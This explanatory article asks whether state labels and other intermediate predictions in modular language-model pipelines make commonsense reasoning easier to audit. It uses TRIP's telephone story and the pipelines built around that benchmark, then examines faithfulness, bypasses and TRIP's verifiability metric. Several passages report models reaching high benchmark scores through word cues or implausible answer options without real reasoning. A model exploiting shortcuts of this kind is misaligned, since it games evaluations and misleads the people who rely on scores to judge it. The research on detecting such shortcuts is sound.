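# Checkable intermediate predictions in modular language models: do they make commonsense reasoning easier to audit?

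## What is a checkable intermediate prediction, and what would make a system auditable?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to predict words. Developers can train it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning, so that it sorts texts into classes or answers questions. Many early experiments on this subject used BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) to sort texts into classes, whereas today's chatbots write out their answers.

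Commonsense reasoning is reasoning with everyday knowledge that people rarely state, for instance that a potato is in pieces after somebody cuts it. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes it as using ordinary experience to achieve ordinary practical goals, and adds that its conclusions are mostly tentative, so a reasoner may have to withdraw them when more information comes in. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), a review of earlier definitions, found no systematic list of features that distinguishes commonsense knowledge from other kinds. Researchers mostly work around the lack of a clear definition by building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. The end task is the question on which a benchmark finally scores a system.

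Designers train an end-to-end system on the final answers and assign no meaning to the steps between text and answer. A modular pipeline has parts with named jobs, each passing its output to the next. One part might label the state of every object in a story, another look for contradictions among the labels, and another choose the answer. The labels are intermediate predictions, meaning outputs that come before the final answer and that a person can read and judge separately. This makes them appealing, though it is harder to say how much they help a person find mistakes.

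### The telephone story

*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced TRIP, a benchmark of paired short stories that differ in one sentence. The end task is to pick the more plausible story. Crowd workers first wrote sensible stories about concrete household actions. Other workers then replaced a sentence with one that is fine by itself but impossible given the rest of the story. In one pair, both stories begin with Ann sitting in a chair, unplugging the telephone, picking up a pencil and opening a book. In Story A she then writes in the book, and in Story B she hears the telephone ring.

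TRIP also has annotations for what lies behind the answer. For the people and objects in each sentence, annotators recorded physical attributes, 20 in all, such as whether an object is wet, open or connected to power. A state label gives one such property of one entity at one point in the text, with the value true, false or unknown. A precondition is what must hold before the event in a sentence, and an effect is what holds afterwards. For Story B the labels that matter are these, including a "running" label that Storks and colleagues added in their slides on the benchmark:

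| Sentence in Story B | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Ann unplugged the telephone. | telephone: powered = true | telephone: powered = false |
| 5. Ann heard the telephone ring. | telephone: powered = true | telephone: powered = true, running = true |

The effect of sentence 2 contradicts the precondition of sentence 5. Sentences 3 and 4 are about a pencil and a book, so neither restores the power.

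The conclusion is tentative, as commonsense conclusions usually are. If Ann had pulled a mobile phone off its charger, it could still ring, and Story B would be plausible. The labels depend on a default reading of "telephone" that most people share.

### What an inspector can check

Suppose first that a system outputs only "Story A". An inspector can check only whether that answer is right, and a coin toss would be right half the time. For some years, researchers treated high accuracy over many items as good evidence of understanding.

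*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed that a model can score well on a reasoning benchmark by relying on word cues. Each item gave a claim and a reason, and the system had to choose which of two unstated assumptions connected them. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two candidate assumptions alone, without the claim or reason, it still reached 71%. Much of the signal came from small words. In 64% of the items only one candidate contained "not", and picking that candidate was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the right answer swapped, so that such cues pointed to each answer equally often. BERT's best run fell to 53%.

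The difficulty has persisted since BERT was released in 2018. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined HellaSwag, a popular commonsense benchmark in which a system picks the best continuation of a text. When they deleted the text or replaced it with filler Latin, about 68% of the predictions from a range of open models stayed the same. They also found wildly implausible material among the wrong options in 85% of the items they annotated, so a model could often succeed by ruling those options out. TRIP may have the same problem. Storks and colleagues reached up to 97% accuracy by fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the choice between stories, but they doubted that the figure was valid because it didn't show how the model chose.

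A high score on partial input does not prove that a model is cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models only the answer options from a set of grade-school science questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7%, well above chance. But the text that the models wrote before answering often contained an attempt to work out the missing question, and reconstructing a question from its options takes knowledge. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the models answered correctly, against 9% when they answered wrongly. Accuracy alone could not show whether the models were cheating, so Balepur and colleagues had to read the text that came before the answer.

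They read chain of thought, the free-form reasoning text that a model writes on the way to its answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces the term to a paper by Wei and colleagues, who used it to mean a series of "intermediate natural language reasoning steps". For the telephone pair, a model might write that Ann unplugged the telephone, that it therefore had no power and could not ring, and that Story A is more plausible. An inspector can check each of those claims. But the model might instead write that a call at that moment would be odd, and never mention power. This omission is hard to count as an error because free text has no slot that the model must fill.

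It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two remarks in one model's solution to a geometry problem, both questioning, in much the same words, whether there has been a mistake. The researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each remark. The first remark made no difference to the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer, and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

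A table of state labels has fixed slots and fixed values, so a script can compare every entry with a gold label, the label that human annotators gave, and count the mistakes for each attribute over thousands of stories. It can also apply a rule to detect contradictions. Explicit steps make errors easy to locate and count in other fields too. *SCOPE* (2026), which studies a theorem-proving system that works in symbolic steps, traced all 101 of the system's errors to the last step of the chain, and found that in 55 of them the system had given the wrong step a probability of at least 0.9. However, somebody has to choose the attributes beforehand. If the conflict in a story depended on who owned a telephone, TRIP's 20 attributes could not record it.

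The line between free text and labels is not sharp, because software can convert free text into labels. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts written reasoning into explicit state transitions and then checks them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a simple parser to extract every statement that an entity has or lacks an attribute, then tests each one with a theorem prover. The converter can also introduce errors. In the second study, 10.6% of the audited reasoning traces failed a strict test of whether the text supported the answer. The paper treats this figure as an upper bound, because the test also fails valid reasoning that skips a step.

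### Correct, consistent, faithful

A label is correct if it matches the standard, usually the gold label. A set of labels is consistent with an answer if the two agree. (TRIP's consistency score is stricter, since it requires both the right answer and the right pair of conflicting sentences.) Labels are faithful to the degree that the system used them to produce its answer. People tend to confuse these three properties, and the telephone pair shows how they differ.

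Suppose a system labels the telephone "powered = true" after sentence 2 and picks Story B. The label is wrong but consistent with the answer, since a telephone with power can ring. If the label is also faithful, this is one of the most useful errors an inspector could find, because it traces the fault to how the system interpreted "unplugged" and so shows where to start the repair.

Now suppose the system labels everything correctly but still picks Story B, so its answer disagrees with its labels. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the part that looks for contradictions missed this one or the answer came from somewhere else.

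A system can produce correct labels and an answer that agrees with them without using the labels to reach that answer. For example, it might correctly output "powered = false" after sentence 2 and "powered = true" as the precondition of sentence 5, then pick Story A. But it may have picked Story A only because sentences about hearing things appeared more often in the implausible stories in its training data. Comparing its labels with gold labels would not reveal this.

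Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard account of this last property, faithfulness. They define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Under this definition, human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Gold labels cannot measure it either, because they record what a model ought to do, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should include whatever went wrong in the model's reasoning.

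Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof, and this applies directly to modular pipelines. A diagram with an arrow from labels to answer shows what the designers intended, but there may be a bypass, a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the labels. In Storks and colleagues' baseline system for TRIP, for example, the part that looks for conflicts receives a numerical encoding of the text as well as the scores behind the labels.

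A natural way to test whether a system relies on its labels is an intervention, which means deliberately changing a label. If somebody sets "powered = true" after sentence 2 and leaves the rest alone, the conflict in Story B disappears, and a system that relies on its labels should lose most of its preference for Story A. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that the results of comparable tests on free-form reasoning varied widely across 16 frontier models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected something like this. They thought strict faithfulness was unattainable in practice and asked researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models and inputs.

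### Four conditions for an audit

Auditability is broader than any of these. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system works. *AuditMAI* (2024) gives a definition closer to the scale of a single answer, requiring that an auditor be able to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for concrete questions. For a system that answers questions about Ann's telephone, auditability is best defined as how well an inspector can use what the system exposes to find out whether, where and why it went wrong.

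Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a standard from financial auditing: a claim is auditable only if somebody has fixed the policy, the scope, the records and the decision rule before reaching a verdict. The verdict may be that the evidence is inconclusive. "This pipeline is transparent" does not meet this standard, but "On these 300 stories, reversing the decisive label changes the answer at least nine times in ten" would if the records were available.

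Four conditions must hold for intermediate predictions to make a system auditable. The system must expose the predicted labels, there must be a standard for checking them, the answer must depend on them, and inspectors who use them must find errors. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

Exposure depends on who can see the labels. Suppose a pipeline labels the telephone and derives its answer from the labels, but writes them to a log that only the developer can open. The developer's engineers can check the labels and use them to trace faults. An outside inspector sees only the answer, "Story A", and can't do either.

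An inspector can see every label and still lack a standard for judging whether each one is correct. Suppose the attribute is "ready" instead of "powered", and nobody has defined it. The system outputs "telephone: ready = false" after sentence 2, requires "ready = true" before sentence 5, and picks Story B. The inspector can still catch the mismatch between the labels and the answer, but can't determine whether the first label is correct, because one annotator will take "ready" to mean plugged in and another within reach.

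State labels could help an inspector catch errors even if the system's answers did not depend on them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it because odd-looking explanations accompany wrong answers, although the highlighting does not reflect how the model decided. Similarly, if the telephone's labels came out garbled whenever the system was about to pick Story B, an inspector would learn to distrust those answers and would catch real errors, even though repairing the labels would not change the answers.

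The last condition is that a person inspecting the labels can realistically spot a wrong one. Suppose a pipeline's labels are public, well defined and decisive for the answer, but it has wrongly output "powered = true" after sentence 2 of Story B. TRIP tracks 5 attributes for people and 15 for objects, and every sentence of the story mentions Ann and one object. Listing these attributes before and after each of the five sentences gives 200 entries, nearly all of them irrelevant to the telephone. A tired inspector may well miss the wrong entry, even though it is listed with the others.

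## How does a modular pipeline get from a story to state labels to an answer?

The baseline system that Storks and colleagues published with TRIP in 2021 has four parts. A language model turns the text into numbers, a set of classifiers turns those numbers into state labels, a conflict detector predicts which sentences contradict each other, and a last step compares the two stories. Later designs also predict labels before answers but connect the parts differently, and these connections largely determine what an inspector can learn from the labels.

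### From a sentence to a state label

The baseline uses BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa as its language model, depending on the version. For each pair of entity and sentence, the model takes as input the entity's name followed by the sentence, such as "telephone" and then "Ann unplugged the telephone". It outputs an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the sentence as it concerns that entity.

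The embedding is computed from a single sentence, so nothing earlier in the story can affect it. "Ann heard the telephone ring" gets the same embedding whether or not Ann has just unplugged the telephone. This suits the labelling task, since a telephone needs power to ring whatever happened before. But any comparison between sentences has to happen in a later part of the pipeline.

Each embedding then goes to 40 small classifiers, two for each of the 20 attributes. One predicts preconditions and the other predicts effects. The attributes for people are location, hygiene, and whether the person is conscious, dressed or wet. The attributes for objects are location and whether the object exists or is clean, powered, functional, in pieces, wet, open, hot, solid, occupied, running, movable, mixed or edible. Most attributes can be true, false or unknown. Location labels record kinds of movement,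 such as "picked up" or "put in container", so they can show that the ice cream went into a container but not which one.

A classifier gives each value a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. The system displays the value with the highest probability as its label. For the telephone in Story B, the power classifiers might produce these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

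| Telephone: powered | true | false | unknown | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 (unplugged), precondition | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 | true |
| Sentence 2 (unplugged), effect | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | false |
| Sentence 5 (rings), precondition | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.13 | true |

### From labels to a choice of story

The conflict detector handles one entity at a time. For each sentence, it takes the embedding and the raw scores behind all the state predictions, resizes them to the same size and joins them. It then runs a six-layer network over the sequence of sentences and estimates the probability that each sentence conflicts with another. A poster by Storks and colleagues gives an example in which Mary cracks an egg into a pan in sentence 2 and hard-boils it in sentence 4. The egg's scores for the five sentences are 0.11, 0.97, 0.30, 0.94 and 0.22, with the two conflicting sentences scoring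 highest.

For the telephone in Story B, suppose the detector outputs 0.05, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 (again invented). These add up to 1.95. If Ann, the chair, the pencil and the book contribute another 0.35, the total for Story B is 2.30. Suppose the total for Story A, where nothing is wrong, is 0.80. The last step puts a minus sign in front of each total and applies softmax:

P(Story A is the plausible one) = e^(−0.80) / (e^(−0.80) + e^(−2.30)) ≈ 0.82

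The system picks Story A. This step involves no learning, and anyone with the conflict scores can redo the arithmetic by hand.

The step before it is harder to check, because the state predictions are only one of the detector's two inputs. Suppose the effect classifier wrongly outputs "powered = true" after sentence 2, so that the labels no longer conflict. The detector also receives the embedding of "Ann unplugged the telephone", so it may still flag sentences 2 and 5, and the system may still pick Story A. An inspector would then find a wrong label, a correct pair of conflicting sentences and a correct answer, but nothing to show how the detector found the correct pair despite the wrong label.

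### What the training rewards

Training adjusts the whole system at once to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. In the TRIP baseline the loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

L = λp·Lp + λf·Lf + λc·Lc + λs·Ls

Lp covers the precondition labels, Lf the effect labels, Lc the conflicting sentences and Ls the choice of story. Each is a cross-entropy loss, which at its simplest is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the correct value. With the invented numbers above, the loss for the effect label for sentence 2 is −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. If the system had given "false" a probability of only 0.04, the loss would have been about 3.2. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss than hesitant ones.

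The λs are weights that Storks and colleagues chose in preliminary experiments. Each of the 20 attributes has a weight of 0.02 for preconditions and 0.02 for effects, so preconditions and effects total 0.4 each. Conflict detection and story choice get 0.1 each. The state labels therefore have four-fifths of the weight, but their influence is probably smaller, because most attributes are irrelevant to most sentences, and a classifier that has learned to output "unknown" for those adds very little loss.

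Unlike the other parts, Ls rewards the right choice of story however the system arrived at it. When Storks and colleagues dropped Ls and doubled the weight on conflict detection, far more of the right answers came with the right evidence, and accuracy changed little. They suggest this may be because rewarding the final answer drives the system towards statistical cues in the text.

All four parts of the loss could be close to zero even if the labels play no role in the system's answers. Lp and Lf reward correct labels, whether or not the system uses them. Lc rewards finding the right pair of sentences, even if the detector finds that pair from the embeddings alone.

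### Breakpoints: asking about any point in the story

The baseline can fill in only the 20 attributes it has classifiers for. *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (Richardson et al., 2022) replaces the fixed classifiers with questions in ordinary English. The name comes from programming, where a breakpoint is a place where a programmer pauses a running program to inspect its variables.

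Their method puts a marker after each sentence of the story. A language model, T5 in their experiments, processes the story and its markers once and produces a list of numbers, b, for each marker. The same model separately turns a proposition such as "the telephone is powered" into another list, c. A scorer then combines the two:

score(b, c) = bᵀ·M·c + a

M is a grid of learned weights, and a is a learned constant. The scorer multiplies every number in b by every number in c, weights each product by its own entry in M and adds them up. It is called bilinear because the result is linear in each list when the other stays fixed. The scorer has a separate M and a for each of the values true, false and unknown, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. If the true, false and unknown scores for "the telephone is powered" at the marker after sentence 2 were −1, 3 and 0 (invented numbers),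 the probability of "false" would be about 94%.

Richardson and colleagues fit TRIP into this format by using tense to separate preconditions from effects. "The telephone was powered" describes the moment before the event in the sentence, and "the telephone is powered" describes the moment after it.

The main practical gain is speed. The usual alternative processes the whole story again for each point being asked about, so asking about every sentence of a 20-sentence story takes 20 readings. With breakpoints, one reading is enough, and each further question requires only a short encoding of the proposition and a multiplication. On the longer of the two main tasks, this cut training time from about 63 hours to about 34.

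Those two tasks were CLUTRR, which consists of artificial stories about family relations, and bAbI, in which characters walk between rooms and pick up, drop and hand over objects. In both, the model had to judge whether propositions were true at particular points in a story (bAbI has no "unknown" propositions). The table gives the share that it judged correctly on the test sets:

| System | CLUTRR | bAbI |
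|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common value | 41.6% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM, an older kind of network, with repeated readings | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| T5 with repeated readings | 81.9% | 99.1% |
| T5 with breakpoints, one reading | 85.2% | 98.5% |

With a single reading, performance barely fell on bAbI and rose about three points on CLUTRR. These 2022 results come from a model that is small by today's standards, and they are now useful mainly as evidence that the design works.

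Richardson and colleagues also checked whether the judgements were consistent with each other. For example, a model that labels "Derrick is Lisa's father" and "Qiana is Derrick's wife" as true should, in CLUTRR, also label "Qiana is Lisa's mother" as true. On stories of the lengths used in training, the best run judged 95.7% of propositions correctly, yet about 26% of stories contained at least one violation of such a rule. On longer stories, accuracy fell to 69.2% and nearly 98% of stories contained a violation. With about 15 rules per story, a few wrong judgements are enough to cause violations in most stories. This partly helps an inspector, because a program can detect a contradiction among the labels even when it can't identify which label is wrong.

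A less obvious problem is that the numbers at a marker can depend on later sentences, because T5 processes the story in both directions. In Story B, the ringing in sentence 5 could influence the judgement about power after sentence 2. Richardson and colleagues blocked later markers in one layer of their system but let the main encoder use later text, because some questions need it.

The larger difference from the baseline is how the system gets its answer. For TRIP, the breakpoint model processes the text of both stories and writes "A" or "B". To find the conflicting sentences, it processes one story and writes their numbers. Its judgements about propositions don't feed into either output, and the diagram shows no arrow from labels to answer. The judgements and outputs come from the same underlying model, and training them together may well have helped (the system scored far above the baseline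 on TRIP). Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relation between the judgements and the answers is unclear, and that the model may give answers that contradict its own judgements.

### Pipelines that pass text

Other systems break a question into smaller questions and pass the answers along as text. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) describes one called ModularQA. A question generator writes the next small question, and either a reading model or a calculator answers it. The reading model was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are short phrases in a given passage. The calculator is ordinary code that performs a few operations, such as finding the difference between two dates.

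In one of their examples, the question is how many days passed between the Battle of Aidenbach and the Sendling Christmas Day Massacre. The generator first writes a question about the date of the battle, and the reading model returns 8 January 1706. The generator then writes a question about the date of the massacre, and the reading model returns 25 December 1705. Finally, the generator sends both dates to the calculator, which returns 14.

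The generator gets the original question and the earlier questions and answers, but not the passage. The reading model gets the passage and the small question, but not the original question. The calculator gets only the expression it has to work out, so the 14 can only have come from the two dates.

Khot and colleagues created example decompositions to train the generator by working backwards from the answers. If the answer to "How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound?" is 1, a program looks for two numbers in the passage that differ by 1, such as 2003 and 2002. For each number, another model then writes a question with that number as its answer, and these questions become training data. This avoids the expense of having people write the decompositions, but the training examples are reconstructions of how somebody could have reached the answer.

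ModularQA also searches over alternatives, sampling several possible questions at each step, following the more promising chains, and keeping the one with the best score. Part of that score comes from a model trained to distinguish chains that lead to right answers from those that lead to wrong ones. On questions from DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic over a passage, the system scored 87.9 out of 100 with the search and 60.2 when it took the most likely question at every step. Someone who sees only the winning chain doesn't know what answers the rejected chains reached, and a close runner-up with a different answer would be a useful warning.

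By 2022, large models could learn a small task from a few examples in the prompt, so designers no longer had to train each part. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) builds pipelines mostly from prompts to GPT-3. One prompt, the decomposer, lists the steps. Each step goes to a handler, which may be another prompt with its own examples, a further decomposition or an ordinary program such as a search engine. A controller, written in ordinary code, passes the answers between these parts. To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the system gets the list "Jack", "Ryan" from one handler and stores it as #1. It then sends each item in #1 to a second handler, which returns the first letter, and a third handler joins the letters into "J R".

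A pipeline of this kind could work out whether Ann's telephone can ring by answering three questions. The first is whether the telephone has power after Ann unplugs it (no), the second is whether it needs power to ring (yes), and the third is whether it can ring, given those answers (no). An inspector could read and judge every step, and an engineer could test and replace the handler for the first question without changing the others.

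Passing text between parts can also cause errors, because the receiving part has to find the information it needs in the sending part's output. Earlier systems for mathematical word problems found the final number by searching the model's reasoning for the words "answer is". When Khot and colleagues used a second GPT-3 prompt to extract the number instead, the score rose from 78% to 95% on one set of problems and from 36% to 50.6% on another. Many of the apparent arithmetic errors had been failures to extract the answer.

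Passing text between modules can also let the final answer bypass an intermediate one. In one prompt from *Decomposed Prompting*, the question is which country manufactured a roller coaster called Lost Gravity. The first handler returns Mack Rides as the manufacturer, and the second returns Germany as the country Mack Rides is from. The last handler answers from the original question and the documents retrieved in the earlier steps, without receiving the answer "Germany". The intermediate answers helped to find those documents, but if the second handler had returned "Austria", the last one could still have answered "Germany" from the documents.

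### Pipelines that pass typed fields

Programs can't easily check free text passed between steps, so many recent systems make each step fill in a form, or schema, whose named fields accept only certain kinds of value. The pipeline in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) works in three steps. It identifies the entities in a question, gathers facts about them and answers the question. Before each next step starts, software checks that every field in the form has the right type and that the fields agree with one another, for example that the stated number of facts matches the number listed. If a form fails, the model gets the error message and up to three more tries.

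Some models need more attempts than others to fill in the forms. The minimum is three per question, one for each step. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from more than one document, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. A form that passes can still be false. For example, "Telephone: powered = true" has the right type, so it would pass any check of this sort even after Ann has unplugged the telephone.

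A single model can also write the whole form. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had models that process images fill in a form about a physical scene, with fields for the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer. The model has access to the image while it fills in every field. The form looks much like a pipeline's output, but nothing stops the model from choosing the answer first and filling in states to match. Bourigault therefore treats the form as a set of statements to check and doesn't claim that it reveals how the model computed its answer.

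Other designers separate the steps and restrict what passes between them. In *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025), a "world-state writer" maintains a description of a scene as code, and a "world-state reader" uses the current description to respond to requests, such as putting a cyan block on a yellow one. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for evaluating arguments, uses one algorithm to turn a passage into a typed record and another to turn that record into a verdict. The second algorithm receives only the record from the first.

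Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, tested how much this restriction matters. Their system predicts the next message a player of a text-based game will read, in three stages. First, a language model takes the game's history and writes the current state as a list of facts in a fixed format. Next, it takes only that list and the player's action, and updates the list to reflect the action. Finally, it takes only the updated list and the action, and writes the next message. The same model performs all three stages with different prompts, but it receives the history only in the first.

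Gao and colleagues call this arrangement strict. They compared it with a leaky one, in which the model also writes a state but still has the history when it predicts the message. They show that a leaky system can in principle predict perfectly while its state contains no information, because it could write the same state every time and predict from the history. If two histories lead a strict system to the same state but call for different predictions, it will get at least one wrong, so good predictions are evidence that the state holds the information needed to make them.

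The strict version is harder to train because its lists are text, and the usual methods for adjusting a network can't pass corrections back through text. Gao and colleagues had the model generate a tree of several candidate lists, several updated lists for each candidate, and several predicted messages for each update. They scored the messages against the real one and rewarded each list with the average score of the branches below it. A further reward depends on how many of the facts in a list make the prediction worse when deleted, which discourages padding.

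The experiments mostly support the argument. Gao and colleagues scored the predicted messages and the lists of facts by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system states false facts or omits true ones. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on the most complex situations in the game environment TextWorld, the strict and leaky versions predicted messages about equally well, scoring 0.71 and 0.69. But the strict version's lists of facts scored 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the leaky version's.

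With a score of 0.53, the strict lists were also far from correct, even though every prediction had to go through them. The model may have filled gaps with what usually happens in such games, or it may have used some of the lists' terms in unusual ways. Closing the bypass guarantees that the answer comes through the list, but a person reading the list may still interpret its terms differently from how the model uses them. The lists also got worse as the system predicted further ahead without new information, falling from 0.33 after one step to 0.25 after nine in a separate test of the same model.

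### Three differences between the designs

The table compares five of these designs by who decides what the labels can express, what form a label takes when it reaches the next module, and what else that module receives.

| Design | Who fixes the vocabulary | How labels pass on | What else the next module receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP baseline | Annotators, with 20 attributes | As raw scores for every value | An embedding of the text |
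| Breakpoint model | Whoever writes the propositions | They don't | The full story |
| ModularQA | The question generator, plus a few calculator operations | As text | The passage (reading model) or nothing (calculator) |
| Decomposed Prompting | The prompt writer, who names the steps | As text | It varies, and may include the original question and documents |
| Strict belief states | The game simulator's list of facts | As text in a fixed format | Only the player's action |

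Storks and colleagues took some of their 20 fixed attributes from earlier lists and settled on the final set after examining the conflicts in a random sample of implausible stories from TRIP. The list therefore fits the benchmark, but there is no reason to expect it to fit stories from elsewhere. Breakpoint models accept any English sentence, so one could ask whether the telephone belongs to Ann and get a probability. That number may be meaningless, though, because the propositions used in training for TRIP came from the same 20 attributes and the model was never trained to judge ownership.

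The choice between scores and text affects whether the inspector sees what the next module receives. In the TRIP baseline, the inspector sees only a label, which is the same for a probability of 0.51 as for 0.99. The conflict detector receives the underlying scores, so it can discount a doubtful label. In ModularQA, the calculator receives exactly the dates that the inspector reads. The inspector can also change a date and see how the result changes. For example, if the battle had been on 9 January, the calculator would return 15. However, the text doesn't include the reading model's confidence, so the calculator uses a date that scored only slightly above the alternatives as if it were certain.

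The last column matters most for deciding whether the labels explain the answer. Gao and colleagues removed every extra input and lost little or no accuracy. But when Storks and colleagues took the embeddings away from their conflict detector and left only the state predictions, its performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. Gao and colleagues had trained a much newer model specifically to work without the history. Their vocabulary also came from the simulator that had generated the text, so the list could always express the facts needed to predict the next message. They also point out that later stages can't recover anything the first stage misses. A story about Ann's household has no simulator to supply the vocabulary, and a strict pipeline for it would fail on every conflict that its designers had not thought to label.

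## How are state labels checked, and how reliable are the checks?

The most direct check compares each state label with a gold label, so it can't be more reliable than the gold labels. TRIP is a good case to examine because it has gold labels for the choice of story, the conflicting sentences and the states.

### How people made TRIP's gold labels

To avoid ambiguity, Storks and colleagues asked writers to set each story in one of six rooms of a house, use simple declarative sentences, and leave out mental actions such as liking or thinking. After removing incoherent stories, they had 675 plausible and 1,472 implausible ones. The test set contains 351 of the implausible stories, each paired with its plausible original. With so few pairs, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

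For each implausible story, an annotator marked the sentence where the story first becomes impossible and the earlier sentence that explains why. In Ann's story these are sentences 5 and 2. State labels were "irrelevant" by default. TRIP has about 36,600 state labels, roughly 17 per story. That is far fewer than the number of possible entries, so the total presumably leaves out the irrelevant ones.

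One annotator labelled the states in the training stories by hand. For the validation and test stories, Storks and colleagues trained classifiers on those labels to propose new ones, which a second annotator revised. This saved a lot of work, but a person revising proposals may leave a plausible mistake uncorrected, and a system that makes the same mistake would then be marked correct. The classifiers were built on a small version of RoBERTa, which is also one of the models tested on the benchmark.

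To measure agreement, Storks and colleagues compared two annotators on some of the training stories. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label is very common. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 entries, using "unknown" 90 times and "true" 10 times, and agree on 96. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. Both annotators mark 8 of the same entries "true", and each marks 2 more "true" that the other marks "unknown", so they disagree on 4 of the 12 entries that at least one of them marked "true".

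Annotators' agreement on which sentences conflict was close to perfect, with a kappa of 0.929 on 100 stories. Kappa for the state labels was 0.79 on 157 sentences from 31 stories. That is good by the usual conventions, but the annotators may still have disagreed substantially about the less common labels, which tend to be the ones that explain a conflict. A high kappa also doesn't rule out mistakes that both annotators made.

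### Accuracy, consistency and verifiability

TRIP's three scores are all percentages of the same set of story pairs, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

- Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the system picks the plausible story.
- Consistency is the share for which it also identifies the two conflicting sentences in the implausible story.
- Verifiability is the share for which it does both of these and also gets the underlying states right.

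Here is how a made-up system might do on ten pairs:

| Pairs | Story | Conflicting sentences | States in those sentences | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Right | Right | Right | All three scores |
| 4 | Right | Right | One of three wrong | Accuracy, consistency |
| 5 | Right | Right | None predicted for the earlier sentence | Accuracy, consistency |
| 6 | Right | Three flagged instead of two | Right | Accuracy |
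| 7, 8 | Right | Wrong pair | Wrong | Accuracy |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Right | Nothing |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nothing |

The system picks the right story for eight of the ten pairs, so its accuracy is 80%. It also picks the right sentences for pairs 1 to 5, so its consistency is 50%. For pairs 1 to 3, it also gets the states right, so its verifiability is 30%. Dividing verifiability by accuracy gives the share of right answers that also had the right sentences and states, which here is three out of eight.

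Random guessing adds very little to a system's verifiability score. Storks and colleagues found that a system making every prediction at random scored 49.5% on accuracy and 0.0% on verifiability.

### What the verifiability rule accepts and rejects

A footnote to the TRIP paper gives the exact rule. The system must predict at least one non-default value for the effects of the earlier conflicting sentence and at least one for the preconditions of the later one, and every non-default value it predicts there must be correct.

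This leaves most labels unchecked. Of the 200 entries for Ann's story, the rule covers the 20 effects of sentence 2 and the 20 preconditions of sentence 5. The system could be wrong about the pencil, the book and the entire plausible story and still score the point.

The rule also allows omissions. Suppose the gold labels record that the telephone is functional, meaning not broken, both after Ann unplugs it and before it rings. Read literally, the rule would accept a system that predicted "functional = true" in both places and never mentioned power. The labels also don't have to contradict each other. In one example that passes, the system predicts that a box is in pieces after sentence 4, and in sentence 5 somebody opens it. The reader has to know that a box in pieces can't be opened.

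On the other hand, a system fails if even one label is wrong. If each non-default prediction has an independent 90% chance of being right, a system that makes two of them passes 81% of the time and one that makes eight passes 43% of the time. The rule therefore favours systems that make fewer such predictions. In *From Heuristic to Analytic*, Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023) trained their fine-tuned models only on the states that cause conflicts, to help the models learn the states that matter most. This training may also lead the models to make fewer of the extra predictions that the rule penalises.

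Some of the rejected labels are near misses. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding*, looked at cases where their system found the right sentences but the wrong states. In one story John forgets his notebook at home and later takes it out. The system labelled the notebook "picked up", whereas the gold label was "taken out of container". In another, Ann puts her pants on and then irons them. The system predicted that the pants were not wet after she put them on, which most people would accept, but the gold label was "irrelevant". (It also predicted that they were wet before she ironed them, which is a real mistake.)

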